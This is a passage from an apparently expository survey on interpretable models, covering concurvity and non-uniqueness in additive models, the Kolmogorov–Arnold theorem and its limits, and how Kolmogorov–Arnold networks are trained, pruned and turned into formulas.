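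Purification can use Hooker's condition, but it must then weight every combination of values by its probability, which is hard to estimate with many inputs. Lengerich and colleagues compared equal weights, observed frequencies and a blend of the two, and found that the strength of the COMPAS effects varied considerably with the weights. Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, avoids estimating the full distribution by imposing the condition on average over the cells into which each tree divides the data. This turns the task into a least-squares problem, but the computation is practical only for shallow trees.

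### Concurvity

None of these conditions helps when one input repeats another. Suppose that some function h1 of the first input nearly equals some function h2 of the second for every case in the data. Then, for any number Δ,

f1(x1) + f2(x2) ≈ [f1(x1) + Δ·h1(x1)] + [f2(x2) − Δ·h2(x2)]

because the added and subtracted parts cancel. This is concurvity, and it can equally involve a sum of functions of several other inputs. In the lender's records, years in work always equals age minus 18. Starting from 2 × years in work, Δ = −1 gives the formula that splits the credit between the two inputs, and Δ = −2 gives the one that uses only age.

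If the match is close but not perfect, one additive model is best, but others may fit the data almost as well. Moving Δ units of credit away from the best model raises the mean squared error by Δ² times the mean squared gap between h1 and h2. With a typical gap of 0.1 and a typical prediction error of 1, shifting a whole unit of credit raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.01. Noise in a modest dataset can easily outweigh that increase.

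Checking the inputs for correlation can miss the problem. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) drew x1 from a bell curve around zero and set x2 to its absolute value. The two inputs are uncorrelated, even though x1 determines x2. When the outcome was x2, a neural additive model used both inputs, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

Zhang and colleagues show how two accurate models can support different stories. They simulated seven inputs and an outcome equal to 2·x1² + x5³ + 2·sin(x6) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because x5 is x3² plus a little noise, x3 to the sixth power is a good substitute for x5³. They trained neural additive models on three sets of inputs, with five random starts for each:

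| Inputs | Average error on new data | Standard deviation across starts |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| x1, x5 and x6 | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| x1, x3 and x6 | 0.539 | 0.009 |

The gap between the last two models is about as large as the variation between random starts. One model has a curve for x5 and doesn't use x3, while the other has a curve for x3 and doesn't use x5. The formula for the outcome contains x5 and not x3, but an analyst with real data would not have the formula.

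### The model and the world

The curves of a given curves-only model are still unique once they are centered. A trained additive model returns a score even for combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, so anyone who can query it can vary one input alone and trace its curve. (KANs have further ambiguities, because a change of scale in one layer can be offset in another.) The two models in the experiment are different functions that nearly agree on the data, and each set of graphs accurately describes its own model.

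An auditor can therefore establish whether a lender's model uses age despite concurvity, but neither the auditor nor the lender can learn from the same records whether age or experience affects repayment. Even an answer to that question may not be causal. In the simulation, changing x3 would change the outcome because x3 influences x5 and x6. A model that omits x3 is correct about the formula, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know the effect of changing x3.

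Explanations of black-box models often mix the model's behavior with correlations in the data. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed model, 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, with data in which x3 is 1 or −1 and x4 is scattered around x3. One common method finds the effect of x4 by fixing it and averaging over all values of the other inputs, which gives 2·x4. Another averages only over the values that tend to occur with that x4, which gives 2·x4 plus the expected value of x3 given x4. At x4 = 1, the results are 2 and about 2.8. The first is the contribution of x4 to the model's score. The second is the score to expect if only x4 is known, and it would not be zero even if the model ignored x4. An auditor who used the second method could therefore wrongly accuse a lender of using an input that its model ignores.

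Herbinger and colleagues propose splitting the data into regions where the methods agree. In this example, they split on x3 to remove the disagreement about x4. They also split on x2 to remove a separate disagreement about x1, whose effect reverses depending on x2 and so averages to zero overall.

### Rules that select one answer

One response to concurvity is to add a rule that makes training prefer some solutions to others. Siems and colleagues penalize a model for correlated contributions. During training they add to the error a multiple of

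R = average over all pairs of |corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))|

so the model gives up some accuracy if that makes the contributions less correlated. On California house prices, they trained neural additive models from 60 random starts with and without the penalty. The penalty raised the average error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64, but made the importance of each input more consistent between runs. Without it, the contributions of population and number of households were large and mostly cancelled each other out. With it, both were small.

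The penalty favors one decomposition, but it may not be the right one. When two inputs were identical, the model used one of them arbitrarily. When their correlation was 0.9, it more often used the input that determined the outcome. But if two correlated inputs both affect the outcome, their true contributions are correlated too, and the penalty pushes the model away from those contributions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and the function min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2. As they strengthened the penalty, the curves became less correlated but remained nonlinearly dependent, and it was still hard to tell what each input contributed. They suggest penalizing any kind of dependence, not only correlation. The test is hard because the minimum of two inputs is partly an interaction, which no pair of curves can reproduce.

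In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) apply a rule to ordinary neural networks after training. They run the network with one input active and the others set to a baseline, then with that input switched off and the others active. By comparing the activity in the last hidden layer, they isolate the part of the prediction that only the chosen input can account for. This gives one curve per input and a remainder for interactions. The separation is unique only if no pattern across the data can come both from the chosen input and from the others, so this method also fails under exact concurvity.

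### Many models instead of one

Leo Breiman called the existence of many near-equal models with different explanations the Rashomon effect. Rather than suppress it, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, compute the whole set of good models. They represent each curve as a series of steps, so that a model is just a list of step heights ω, and they define the Rashomon set as every list whose loss (its prediction error plus penalties for complexity) is below a chosen limit. For a fixed set of steps, the loss is shaped like a bowl around the best model, and the set is close to an ellipsoid:

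(ω − ωc)ᵀ Q (ω − ωc) ≤ 1

Here ωc is the center and the matrix Q sets the width in each direction. The algorithm searches for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the true set. Concurvity stretches the ellipsoid in the direction that shifts credit from one input to another.

Once the computer has the ellipsoid, it can quickly find the smallest and largest importance of an input across all good models, where importance is the average absolute height of the input's curve. If the smallest value is large, every good model relies on the input, and if the largest is small, none does. For the lender's data, the range for age would start at or near zero. The lender could then conclude that the records cannot establish an effect of age and that it could drop age with little or no loss of accuracy. Users can also look for the closest good model in which risk always rises with age, or check whether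 a sudden jump in a curve appears throughout the set or only in one model.

Zhang and colleagues consider this the best compromise at present, because an expert can choose among the candidates using knowledge that isn't in the data. They add that a single stable model may be enough if the aim is to automate a decision predictably. But the range depends on the chosen loss limit and covers only additive models.

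### What the data can settle

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit formula for Hooker's decomposition when the inputs are categorical, with any dependence between them. Each term is a weighted sum of simple functions. Each function is zero except at certain categories, where it equals plus or minus one divided by the probability of the observed values. The weights solve a system of linear equations. This system has a unique solution, and so the terms are unique, if and only if every combination of categories can occur.

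Their smallest counterexample has two bits that are always equal. Any function of the first bit can then be rewritten as a function of the second, so crediting either one is arbitrary. In another, the bits are never both 1. That leaves three combinations, and a constant plus one effect for each bit can fit any three values, so a pair term is unnecessary. Similarly, if no patient has taken both drugs, the records contain no evidence of the danger of combining them, and a model's prediction for someone who takes both is a guess. Ferrere and colleagues stress that the ambiguity comes from the data and affects every additive method.

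When some combinations of input values are missing from the data, their algorithm uses simple terms first, adding single-input effects before pairs. On a dataset of mushrooms with 22 inputs, only 8,124 of about 10¹⁴ possible combinations occur, and single-input effects reproduced a classifier's output almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds. The resulting decomposition is short and exact on the data, but it is one of many that fit. Simple terms may also explain very little. For a network that classifies poker hands, single-input effects accounted for 0.3% of the variation, as expected, since a card's value depends on the others in the hand.

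Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, propose a check that an analyst can run before training anything. They study models of time series in which one variable can strengthen or weaken the effect of another, and ask whether the data can show which variable does so. The check measures how many independent directions the candidate variables vary in, using the eigenvalues λ of their covariance matrix:

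effective rank = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Two uncorrelated variables with equal variance score 2. At a correlation of 0.9 they score 1.1, because they behave almost like a single variable. In simulations with 25,000 time steps, the model never identified the right variables in ten attempts once the correlation between the two true candidates reached 0.99.

In air-quality data from Beijing, the effective rank was above 4 for the variables that might alter the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone. The model ranked temperature first at all four monitoring sites, which agrees with known chemistry. For the link between two sizes of airborne particle, the effective rank was about 3 or lower, and wind speed, the expected influence, never ranked first.

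Interactions can be unreliable even when the effective rank is high. Kuskova and colleagues also examined whether investment conditions alter the effect of natural-resource income on economic growth. The effective rank was high, but of two training runs with different random starts, one selected investment and the other selected openness to trade. The model also predicted growth slightly worse than one without interactions. They therefore recommend training at least twice and distrusting any interaction that changes between runs. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both runs can select the same wrong variable if the true interaction is more complex than the model allows.

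## The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem and the limits of what it guarantees

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem states that a sum of a fixed number of terms, each a curve applied to a sum of curves, can reproduce any continuous function exactly. Anyone can draw these curves, but they can be exact and still reveal almost nothing about the function, so the theorem does not provide a general way to make models readable.

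### The theorem and Hilbert's thirteenth problem

Let f be a continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1. The theorem states that there are continuous one-variable functions gq and ψpq such that

f(x1, …, xd) = Σ gq(ψ1q(x1) + … + ψdq(xd)), summed over q = 0, 1, …, 2d

The theorem represents a function of d inputs with 2d + 1 outer functions g and d(2d + 1) inner functions ψ, so a function of two inputs needs five outer and ten inner functions. The inner functions depend only on d, so the same set works for every target, and only the outer functions change.

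The theorem grew out of Hilbert's thirteenth problem, which David Hilbert posed in 1900. It asks whether the solution x of x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0, which depends on the three numbers a, b and c, can be expressed by substituting functions of only two variables into one another. Hilbert expected the answer to be no. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (Montanelli and Yang, 2019) recounts how the answer came in stages. Andrey Kolmogorov showed in 1956 that any continuous function of more than three variables can be built from functions of three. In 1957 his student Vladimir Arnold reduced three to two, and later that year Kolmogorov reduced two to one, with addition as the only other operation. These results refuted Hilbert's conjecture for continuous functions but did not settle the version of the problem that allows only algebraic functions.

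Later work made the formula more compact. George Lorentz showed in 1962 that one outer function can replace all 2d + 1, and David Sprecher showed in 1965 that the inner functions can be shifted and rescaled copies of a single curve. Any continuous function of a hundred inputs can therefore be built from two curves and a list of constants, so having few curves is not enough to make a model readable.

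*Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) corrects the popular interpretation of the theorem as showing that addition is the only true function of several variables. This interpretation appears in the paper that introduced KANs. The original theorem covers only continuous functions, so it does not apply to division, for example. A more recent theorem extends the formula to every function, but if the target is discontinuous, so is the outer function.

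### Interleaving digits

The formula is very easy to prove if the parts need not be continuous. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) proves this case by interleaving the digits of the inputs. With two inputs, alternating their decimal digits turns 0.12 and 0.34 into the code 0.1324.

This procedure has the nested form. The inner function ψ moves the first digit in front of the decimal point and puts a zero between each digit and the next, which turns 0.12 into 1.02 and 0.34 into 3.04. Then ψ(x)/10 + ψ(y)/100 is 0.102 + 0.0304, or 0.1324. The code determines both inputs, so a single outer function g can decode it and look up the answer:

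f(x, y) = g(ψ(x)/10 + ψ(y)/100)

| x | y | Code | g if the target is x + y | g if the target is x · y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.1324 | 0.46 | 0.0408 |
| 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.4090 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.4999 | 1.48 | 0.4851 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.5000 | 0.50 | 0 |

With y at 0, moving x from 0.48 to 0.49 changes the code from 0.408 to 0.409, but moving x from 0.49 to 0.50 changes it from 0.409 to 0.500. The outer function for x + y also jumps, at every code with finitely many digits. For example, it falls from 1.48 to 0.50 between the neighboring codes 0.4999 and 0.5000, which represent inputs at opposite ends of the range of y. An additive model would represent x + y with two straight lines.

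Suppose that the lender from earlier sections uses a model that ignores age. Let x be years in work and y be age, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In an additive model, the curve for age would be flat. In this decomposition, it is the same steep, jagged curve as in a model that uses only age. The decomposition shows that age is ignored only through g, which returns the same value whatever the second, fourth and sixth digits of the code are. An auditor could discover that the model ignores age without any decomposition, by varying age and watching the score.

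### How the theorem keeps the parts continuous

The continuous version of the theorem also spreads out the digits, much as digit interleaving does. Montanelli and Yang describe an explicit inner function, due to Mario Köppen, that treats the digit 9 specially. In the two-variable case, it maps 0.48 to 0.408, much as interleaving does, and 0.50 to 0.500. It maps 0.49 to 0.454, halfway between those values. The function rises by only 0.008 between 0.40 and 0.48, then by 0.092 between 0.48 and 0.50. The same pattern recurs at every further digit, so magnifying the graph reveals ever smaller steps joined by ever smaller ramps.

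The code is reliable where both inputs fall on nearly flat steps. These steps divide the square of possible inputs into small boxes, and all the points in a box have almost the same code. In the gaps between boxes, at least one input falls on a slope, and the code is unreliable. Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, explains that the theorem needs 2d + 1 terms because of these gaps. Each term uses a copy of the staircase, shifted so that any value of an input falls on a slope in at most one copy. With two inputs and five copies, at most two codes are unreliable at any point, so at least three are reliable.

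Kůrková's *Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks* (1992) then builds the outer function in rounds. In the first round, with two inputs, the outer function returns a third of the target's value in each box. The three good codes add up to approximately the right answer, but the other two can add an error of up to two-thirds of the target's largest value. The next round does the same for the remaining error, using finer boxes. Each round shrinks the largest possible error to a little over two-thirds of what it was, so ten rounds reduce it to about 2% of the target's largest value. The exact outer function is the sum of the functions from infinitely many rounds.

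The inner functions are constructed without reference to the target function. Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate Neural Network Learning*, describes them as giving the data a fine texture that makes it possible to construct an outer function. Valid inner functions are also dense among continuous functions, so one could draw the inner curves in almost any shape and make them work with an arbitrarily small adjustment.

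Dzhenzher (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold stability for discontinuous functions*, proves that for any countable list of continuous, reversible distortions of the hidden layer, one can choose the inner functions so that, whichever distortion is applied, some outer function still reproduces the target exactly. Dzhenzher presents this as a form of robustness, but it requires a new outer function for each distortion, so it does not protect a trained network whose outer function stays fixed. For an auditor, the result is a severe failure of uniqueness, because very different inner curves can belong to exactly the same model.

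### The dispute over neural networks

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that Kolmogorov's formula has the layout of a neural network, with the inner and outer functions as its units. Girosi and Poggio replied in *Representation Properties of Networks* (1989) that the theorem was irrelevant to networks, and also set out their case in a longer memo, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (1989).

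One of their objections was that the inner functions are too rough. A network that learns from examples must give similar outputs for similar inputs to generalize or withstand noise. They compared the inner functions to hashing, a programming technique that scatters data across storage addresses largely regardless of which items are alike.

They also objected that the outer functions depend on the target. A trainable network has units of a fixed shape and adjusts a set of numbers, whereas Kolmogorov's formula requires a new shape for each target. Writing down that shape takes at least as many bits as writing down the target, so the formula reduces the number of variables without making the function any simpler. In the digit code, for example, the outer function is the original function of two inputs, rearranged along a line.

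Kůrková replied in 1991 that both difficulties disappear if an approximation is acceptable. The rough curves are limits of staircases, and an ordinary network can build a staircase by adding up smooth S-shaped steps. Stopping after finitely many steps leaves a standard MLP with two hidden layers. The outer function also becomes a staircase, whose heights are adjustable weights.

The 1992 paper calculates how many units this takes. For d inputs, the first hidden layer has dm(m + 1) units and the second has m²(m + 1)ᵈ, where m grows with the required accuracy and the steepness of the target. Take a target that lies between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than the largest change in any input, and ask for an error of at most 0.1:

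| Number of inputs | m | Units in the second hidden layer | Cells in a simple lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | about 3 million | 25 |
| 10 | 128 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 10 million |

The lookup table achieves the same accuracy by dividing each input's range into five equal parts and storing the target's value at the center of each cell. The unit counts are upper bounds, and Kůrková acknowledged that they are very large and that special kinds of function might need far fewer units. By then, several researchers had proved that a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so the theorem was no longer needed to show this. Kůrková's proof had the advantage of giving an explicit construction and a unit count.

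Kůrková answered the claim that the theorem is irrelevant to neural networks, but the answer does not make them easier to interpret. In the 1992 construction, only the weights into the output unit depend on the target function. Everything before them is the same for all targets up to a given size and steepness. Kůrková counted this as a benefit because it reduces training to a linear regression, but it also means that inspecting both hidden layers would reveal almost nothing about what the network computes. Freedman, who defends the value of the theorem's proof, agrees with the critics that the exact functions appear impossible to train.

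### Why smooth parts are not always available

Even a better proof could not always replace the rough curves with smooth ones. Anatoli Vitushkin had shown this in 1954, three years before Kolmogorov's theorem. *On Hilbert's 13th Problem* (2009) states his result using the ratio of the number of variables to the number of times the function can be differentiated with a continuous result. Some functions in a class with a higher ratio cannot be composed from functions in a class with a lower one.

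The ratio of variables to continuous derivatives is 2 for functions of two variables with one continuous derivative and 1 for functions of one variable with one continuous derivative. Some continuously differentiable functions of two variables therefore cannot be written exactly using only sums and continuously differentiable functions of one variable. Hilbert was right, in a sense, that functions of more variables can be irreducibly more complex, but that complexity depends on smoothness as well as the number of variables.

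Buma Fridman showed in 1967 that the steepness of the inner functions can be bounded, and Actor and Knepley's *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* (2017) gives a way to compute such functions. But Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin proved that the inner functions cannot all have continuous derivatives. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) therefore constructs an approximate decomposition in which both the inner and outer functions have two continuous derivatives.

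Many useful functions do have a smooth and readable form. For example,

x · y = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

uses straight lines inside and two parabolas outside. The theorem guarantees that every continuous function has some exact nested form, but not that it has one like this. KANs, which use smooth curves, depend on the target having such a form or being close to one. Extra layers help with particular functions, but Vitushkin's result applies to compositions of any finite depth, so stacking more layers of smooth curves does not restore the guarantee.

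### Schmidt-Hieber's repair

Schmidt-Hieber's second construction removes the jumps from the outer function by leaving gaps between the codes. It writes each input in binary, interleaves the digits, doubles them so that every digit is 0 or 2, and reads the result in base 3. The codes then lie in the Cantor set, the set of numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written in base 3 without the digit 1.

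Plain binary interleaving gives a code of about ½ both to the point where x is ½ and y is 0 and to a point where x is just below ½ and y is just below 1. The outer function therefore has to jump there if the target depends on y. In the new version, the first point's code is ⅔ and the second's is about ⅓, with no codes in between, so the outer function can take the right value at each end of the gap without a jump.

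If the target is continuous, so is the outer function on the set of codes. Schmidt-Hieber also proves a more precise version. Suppose that changing the inputs by at most h changes the target by at most Q·h^β, for some β no greater than 1. Then changing the code by h changes the outer function by at most

2^β · Q · h^α, where α = β · log 2 / (d · log 3)

For a target of bounded steepness (β = 1), the exponent α is about 0.32 with two inputs and 0.06 with ten. A small exponent allows very abrupt changes. With ten inputs, the first binary digit of the last input is the tenth digit of the code, so raising that input from 0 to ½ moves the code by only 2/3¹⁰, or about 0.00003. If the target returns the last input, the outer function has to rise by ½ over that distance, which is too abrupt to read from a graph even though the function is continuous.

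The construction transfers no smoothness beyond β = 1, so a target with many continuous derivatives gets an outer function no smoother than the one for a target with bounded steepness. The inner function is also discontinuous, unlike Kolmogorov's, because the digits of x still change abruptly at ½. However, a single outer term is enough, and approximating the outer function on the Cantor set takes no more parameters than approximating the original target.

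### A deep network that works as a lookup table

Schmidt-Hieber argues that Kolmogorov's formula is better matched to a deep network than to the usual network with two hidden layers, one for the inner functions and one for the outer, because computing the inner function takes many simple steps. For example, to find the binary digits of 0.625, one first checks whether it is at least ½. It is, so the first digit is 1, and subtracting ½ and doubling the remainder gives 0.25. That is below ½, so the next digit is 0, and doubling gives 0.5, so the last digit is 1. Each repetition extracts one digit, and a few ReLU units can carry it out almost exactly.

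Keeping K digits of each input requires a network with 2K + 3 hidden layers. Nearly all of them extract digits, using a number of parameters proportional to K times d. The last hidden layer represents the outer function and has 2^(Kd) + 1 units. With two inputs and five digits each, the network has 13 hidden layers, the last with 1,025 units. With ten inputs and five digits each, the last layer would have about 10¹⁵ units. The error shrinks in proportion to 2^(−βK), the best possible rate for this number of parameters if only β and Q are known about the target. The construction therefore needs far fewer parameters than Kůrková's for the same accuracy, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

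The early layers determine which small cube the inputs fall in, and the last hidden layer holds the target's value for that cube. Schmidt-Hieber compares this to methods that fit regression trees, which also divide the inputs into regions and assign a value to each. A small tree can be readable because it has few regions and their boundaries are chosen to suit the data. In this network, the boundaries are the same for every target, and an auditor would have to read a table with 2^(Kd) entries.

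Trained networks may share some of this division of labor. Engineers often reuse a trained network's early layers for a new task and retrain only the last layer, which suggests that the early layers are fairly general. But Schmidt-Hieber notes that the first layers of networks trained on real data still depend somewhat on the task, and that retraining all the layers works better. Freedman proposes checking trained networks for the pattern of slopes that Kolmogorov's inner functions produce, in which most hidden units stay constant under small changes to the input, and which units are active depends on where the input lies.

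## How Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are trained, pruned and turned into formulas

Liu and colleagues designed KANs expecting most functions in science to have a smooth nested form, although the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem does not guarantee one. Their training procedure searches for such a form, prunes it to a few curves, and then tries to match each curve to a known function, such as sine or square.

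### Edge functions and layers

Every connection in a KAN, or edge, has its own function:

φ(x) = wb · x / (1 + e^(−x)) + ws · Σ ci Bi(x)

The first term is a fixed smooth curve that makes training easier. The sum is a spline, as in many additive models, and each fixed bump Bi is nonzero over only a short part of the input's range. Training adjusts the heights ci and the two scales wb and ws. The default settings divide the range into five intervals and use cubic pieces, so each edge has eight bumps and ten adjustable numbers.

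Each node adds the outputs of its incoming edges and passes the total to every outgoing edge. A list of node counts per layer describes the network's shape. A [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 curves, one per edge. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem prescribes this same shape for two inputs.

The bumps cover a bounded range, but the totals at the hidden nodes drift during training, so the software has to move the bumps from time to time. It can also replace a coarse spline with a finer one fitted to it, then continue training. In a [2, 5, 1] KAN with 1,000 training points, refining the splines lowered the test error until each curve had about 50 intervals. With more intervals, the error rose because the network was overfitting.

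A KAN with too few layers can learn rough curves like those in the theorem. Liu and colleagues trained two KANs on a function that squares its four inputs, then takes sines, then an exponential. The KAN with three layers of edges learned smooth curves, while the one with two layers, the shape the theorem prescribes, learned wildly oscillating curves on some edges and was less accurate. Someone who doesn't know the function in advance has to find a suitable depth by trial.

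### From data to a formula

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). They start with a [2, 5, 1] KAN, which has far more curves than the function needs, and add a penalty to the training error to shrink the surplus. The penalty measures the size of an edge by the average absolute value of its function over the training data. It then adds up the sizes in each layer and includes an entropy term,

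S = −Σ pi ln pi

where pi is an edge's share of its layer's total size. Two edges of size 0.5 have the same total as one edge of size 1 and another of size 0, but their entropy is 0.69 instead of 0. The entropy term therefore favors a few large edges over many small ones. Penalizing the total size alone did not remove enough edges.

The strength of the penalty can change what a reader would conclude. In one test, all five hidden nodes stayed active without the penalty, and several of their curves were very similar. With a weak penalty, two nodes remained, nearly identical except for a minus sign. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, only one remained, so someone who inspected the unpenalized network might have inferred five mechanisms where one was enough.

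The software then prunes the network, keeping a hidden node only if its largest incoming and largest outgoing edges both exceed a threshold (0.01 by default). In the example, this leaves a [2, 1, 1] KAN whose three curves look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential.

The user then replaces the curves with named functions, either by recognizing them or by asking the software for suggestions. A plain sine rarely fits as it stands, because training may have stretched or shifted the curve. The software therefore fits c·f(ax + b) + d, searching over a and b and finding c and d by linear regression. The table follows the point x = 0.5, y = 0.5 through two networks that compute the same function:

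| Part of the network | Plain version | Stretched version |
|---|---|---|
| Curve for x | sin(πx) = 1 | 2 sin(πx) + 3 = 5 |
| Curve for y | y² = 0.25 | 2y² = 0.5 |
| Total at the hidden node | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| Output curve, applied to total u | e^u = 3.49 | e^((u − 3)/2) = 3.49 |

Finally, the software retrains the constants a, b, c and d. In the example, the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, which indicates that the formula is exact. The software then prints 1.0·exp(1.0·y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x)).

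This is an easy case because the data come from a short formula whose three functions are all in the library. If a function is missing from the library, the KAN can still learn its shape. For example, a network trained on data from a formula with a Bessel function, a wavy curve common in physics, reproduced the curve numerically, and a physicist might recognize it by eye.

### Why products are hard to read

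A KAN has to build multiplication out of addition and one-variable curves. When Liu and colleagues trained one on xy, pruning left two hidden nodes, and the network used the identity

2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²)

One node adds the inputs and the other adds their squares. For x = 3 and y = 4 the totals are 7 and 25. The output layer squares the 7, subtracts the 25 and halves the result, which gives 12.

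Each of the six curves is simple, either a straight line or a parabola. But the parabola for x is misleading, because for any fixed y the product is a straight line in x. The x² terms from the two nodes cancel, which a reader can discover only by doing the algebra. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up that extends the method for scientific use, describes a KAN that instead learned the difference of (x + y)² and (x − y)², and acknowledges that what the network is doing is far from obvious. For positive inputs, adding logarithms also works and needs only one hidden node. The same function therefore has at least three exact forms with simple curves, and none of them looks like a product.

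*KAN 2.0* addresses this problem by adding nodes that multiply their inputs. When trained on xy, the new network used one of these nodes, and all its curves became straight lines. The network is no longer a pure Kolmogorov superposition, but it is much easier to read.

Some compact forms are meaningful only to an expert. In relativity, two velocities u and v combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv), in units where light has speed 1. Liu and colleagues built a five-layer KAN by hand to compute this, but training produced a two-layer one. They recognized afterward that it used a standard trick. The formula equals tanh(arctanh u + arctanh v), and physicists call arctanh u the rapidity. They caution that networks smaller than a person would design can be harder to interpret.

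### The knot-theory study

The best-known scientific test of KANs concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is deformed. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere trained an MLP to predict one invariant, the signature, from others. They then used attribution methods to find which inputs mattered, which led mathematicians to a new theorem.

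Liu and colleagues repeated the prediction task with a [17, 1, 14] KAN, whose 14 outputs stand for the possible signatures. It correctly classified 81.6% of test knots with about 200 parameters, compared with 78% for DeepMind's MLP with about 300,000. The KAN's single hidden node adds up one curve per invariant, and the prediction depends only on that total. The network is therefore an additive model with learned output curves, and can be read much like other additive models. Three of the 17 curves stood out, and they belonged to the quantities DeepMind had identified: the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μr and μi. A KAN that used only these three inputs reached 78.2% accuracy.

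The two studies disagreed about which of the three inputs mattered most. Liu and colleagues report that DeepMind found the signature depended mostly on μi, whereas the KAN relied mostly on μr. To check, they trained on one input at a time and got 65.0% accuracy with μr alone and 43.8% with μi alone.

Turning the curves into formulas was harder:

| Source of the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians: λμr / (μr² + μi²) | 83.1% |
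| KAN of shape [3, 1] | 62.6% |
| KAN of shape [3, 1, 1] | 71.9% |
| KAN of shape [3, 2, 1] | 84.0% |
| Same shape, refitted as a ratio: 4.76λμr / (3.09μi + 6.05μr² + 3.54μi²) | 82.8% |

The most accurate formula is a hard-to-read combination of exponentials, sines, tangents and an arctangent. The researchers got the readable one at the bottom only after assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials. They also trained 200 KANs to look for any relation among the 18 invariants and found three, all of which mathematicians already knew.

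*KAN 2.0* distinguishes three levels of scientific explanation: which inputs matter, how they group together, and what the exact formula is. The knot study is good evidence that KANs can identify which inputs matter. To find the exact formula, the KAN needed a hint about its form.

A physics example in the same paper had a similar result. Liu and colleagues looked for the boundary between two phases of a quantum system, which theory gives as E + exp(p) = λ cosh p. The automatic procedure produced a long formula that was right in 97.1% of cases. When they chose some functions by hand, they got shorter formulas with accuracies from 95.4% to 97.7%, but none had the theoretical form. In one, as with xy, the product of λ and a cosh appears only if the reader multiplies out a square.

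### How reliable the formulas are

The standard procedure chooses a formula for each curve without regard to the rest of the network. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) identify two weaknesses in this procedure in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. First, different functions can fit the same stretch of curve almost equally well. For example, cos x and 1 − x²/2 differ by less than 0.003 everywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, but at x = 3 the first is −0.99 and the second is −3.5. Small differences in training can therefore lead to different formulas, which give different values outside the range of the data. Second, errors can build up, because replacing a curve with a formula changes the inputs to later curves.

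The procedure was tested on ten physics formulas from a standard benchmark, with a library of 25 functions. For one formula, three runs used different random seeds, which also changed the split between training and test data. The extracted formulas had an average squared error of 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210, so at least one run failed badly.

Sovrano and colleagues propose choosing each function by its effect on the whole network. Their method takes the most important curve that still has no formula, tries each function from the library in its place, briefly retrains the entire network each time, and keeps the function that gives the lowest error. It then moves on to the next curve. For the formula above, the method reduced the average error to 0.74 and the standard deviation to 0.39.

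They also varied the width of the network, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. A version of the new method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas, and its advantage over the standard procedure was statistically significant on six of those. The median error fell by 99.8% in the most favorable case. On the other three formulas, the best results came from naming the curves one at a time in a KAN that used a different kind of bump. The comparison may understate how well the standard procedure works in practice, because Sovrano and colleagues switched off its optional preference for simple functions.

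The drawback is computing time, since naming one curve takes 2,500 steps with 25 candidates and 100 training steps for each. A faster method learns which function to use while the network trains, but on two of the ten formulas it produced no successful run at the reference settings.

These figures measure prediction error, not how often the procedure recovers the true formula. Sovrano and colleagues point out that "correct recovery" has no unique definition without a rule for when two expressions are equivalent, and that different functions can be indistinguishable on a bounded range. The available evidence suggests that standard KANs recover formulas poorly. Liu and colleagues report that KANs came second to last on GEOBENCH, a benchmark for methods that search for formulas. They attribute this to KANs' flexibility, which lets them fit data well without finding any formula, and argue that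 KANs are more useful as interactive tools for scientists.

### Symbolic fidelity

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, measure how many of a network's curves have a short formula at all. They count a curve as expressible if some formula s, built from at most J functions in a stated list, satisfies

‖φ − s‖ ≤ ε · (standard deviation of φ)

where both sides are computed over the values that actually reach the edge. With ε = 0.1, the formula has to explain at least 99% of the curve's variance. Symbolic fidelity is the share of active curves that pass, and a curve is active if it contributes more than a negligible part of the variation.

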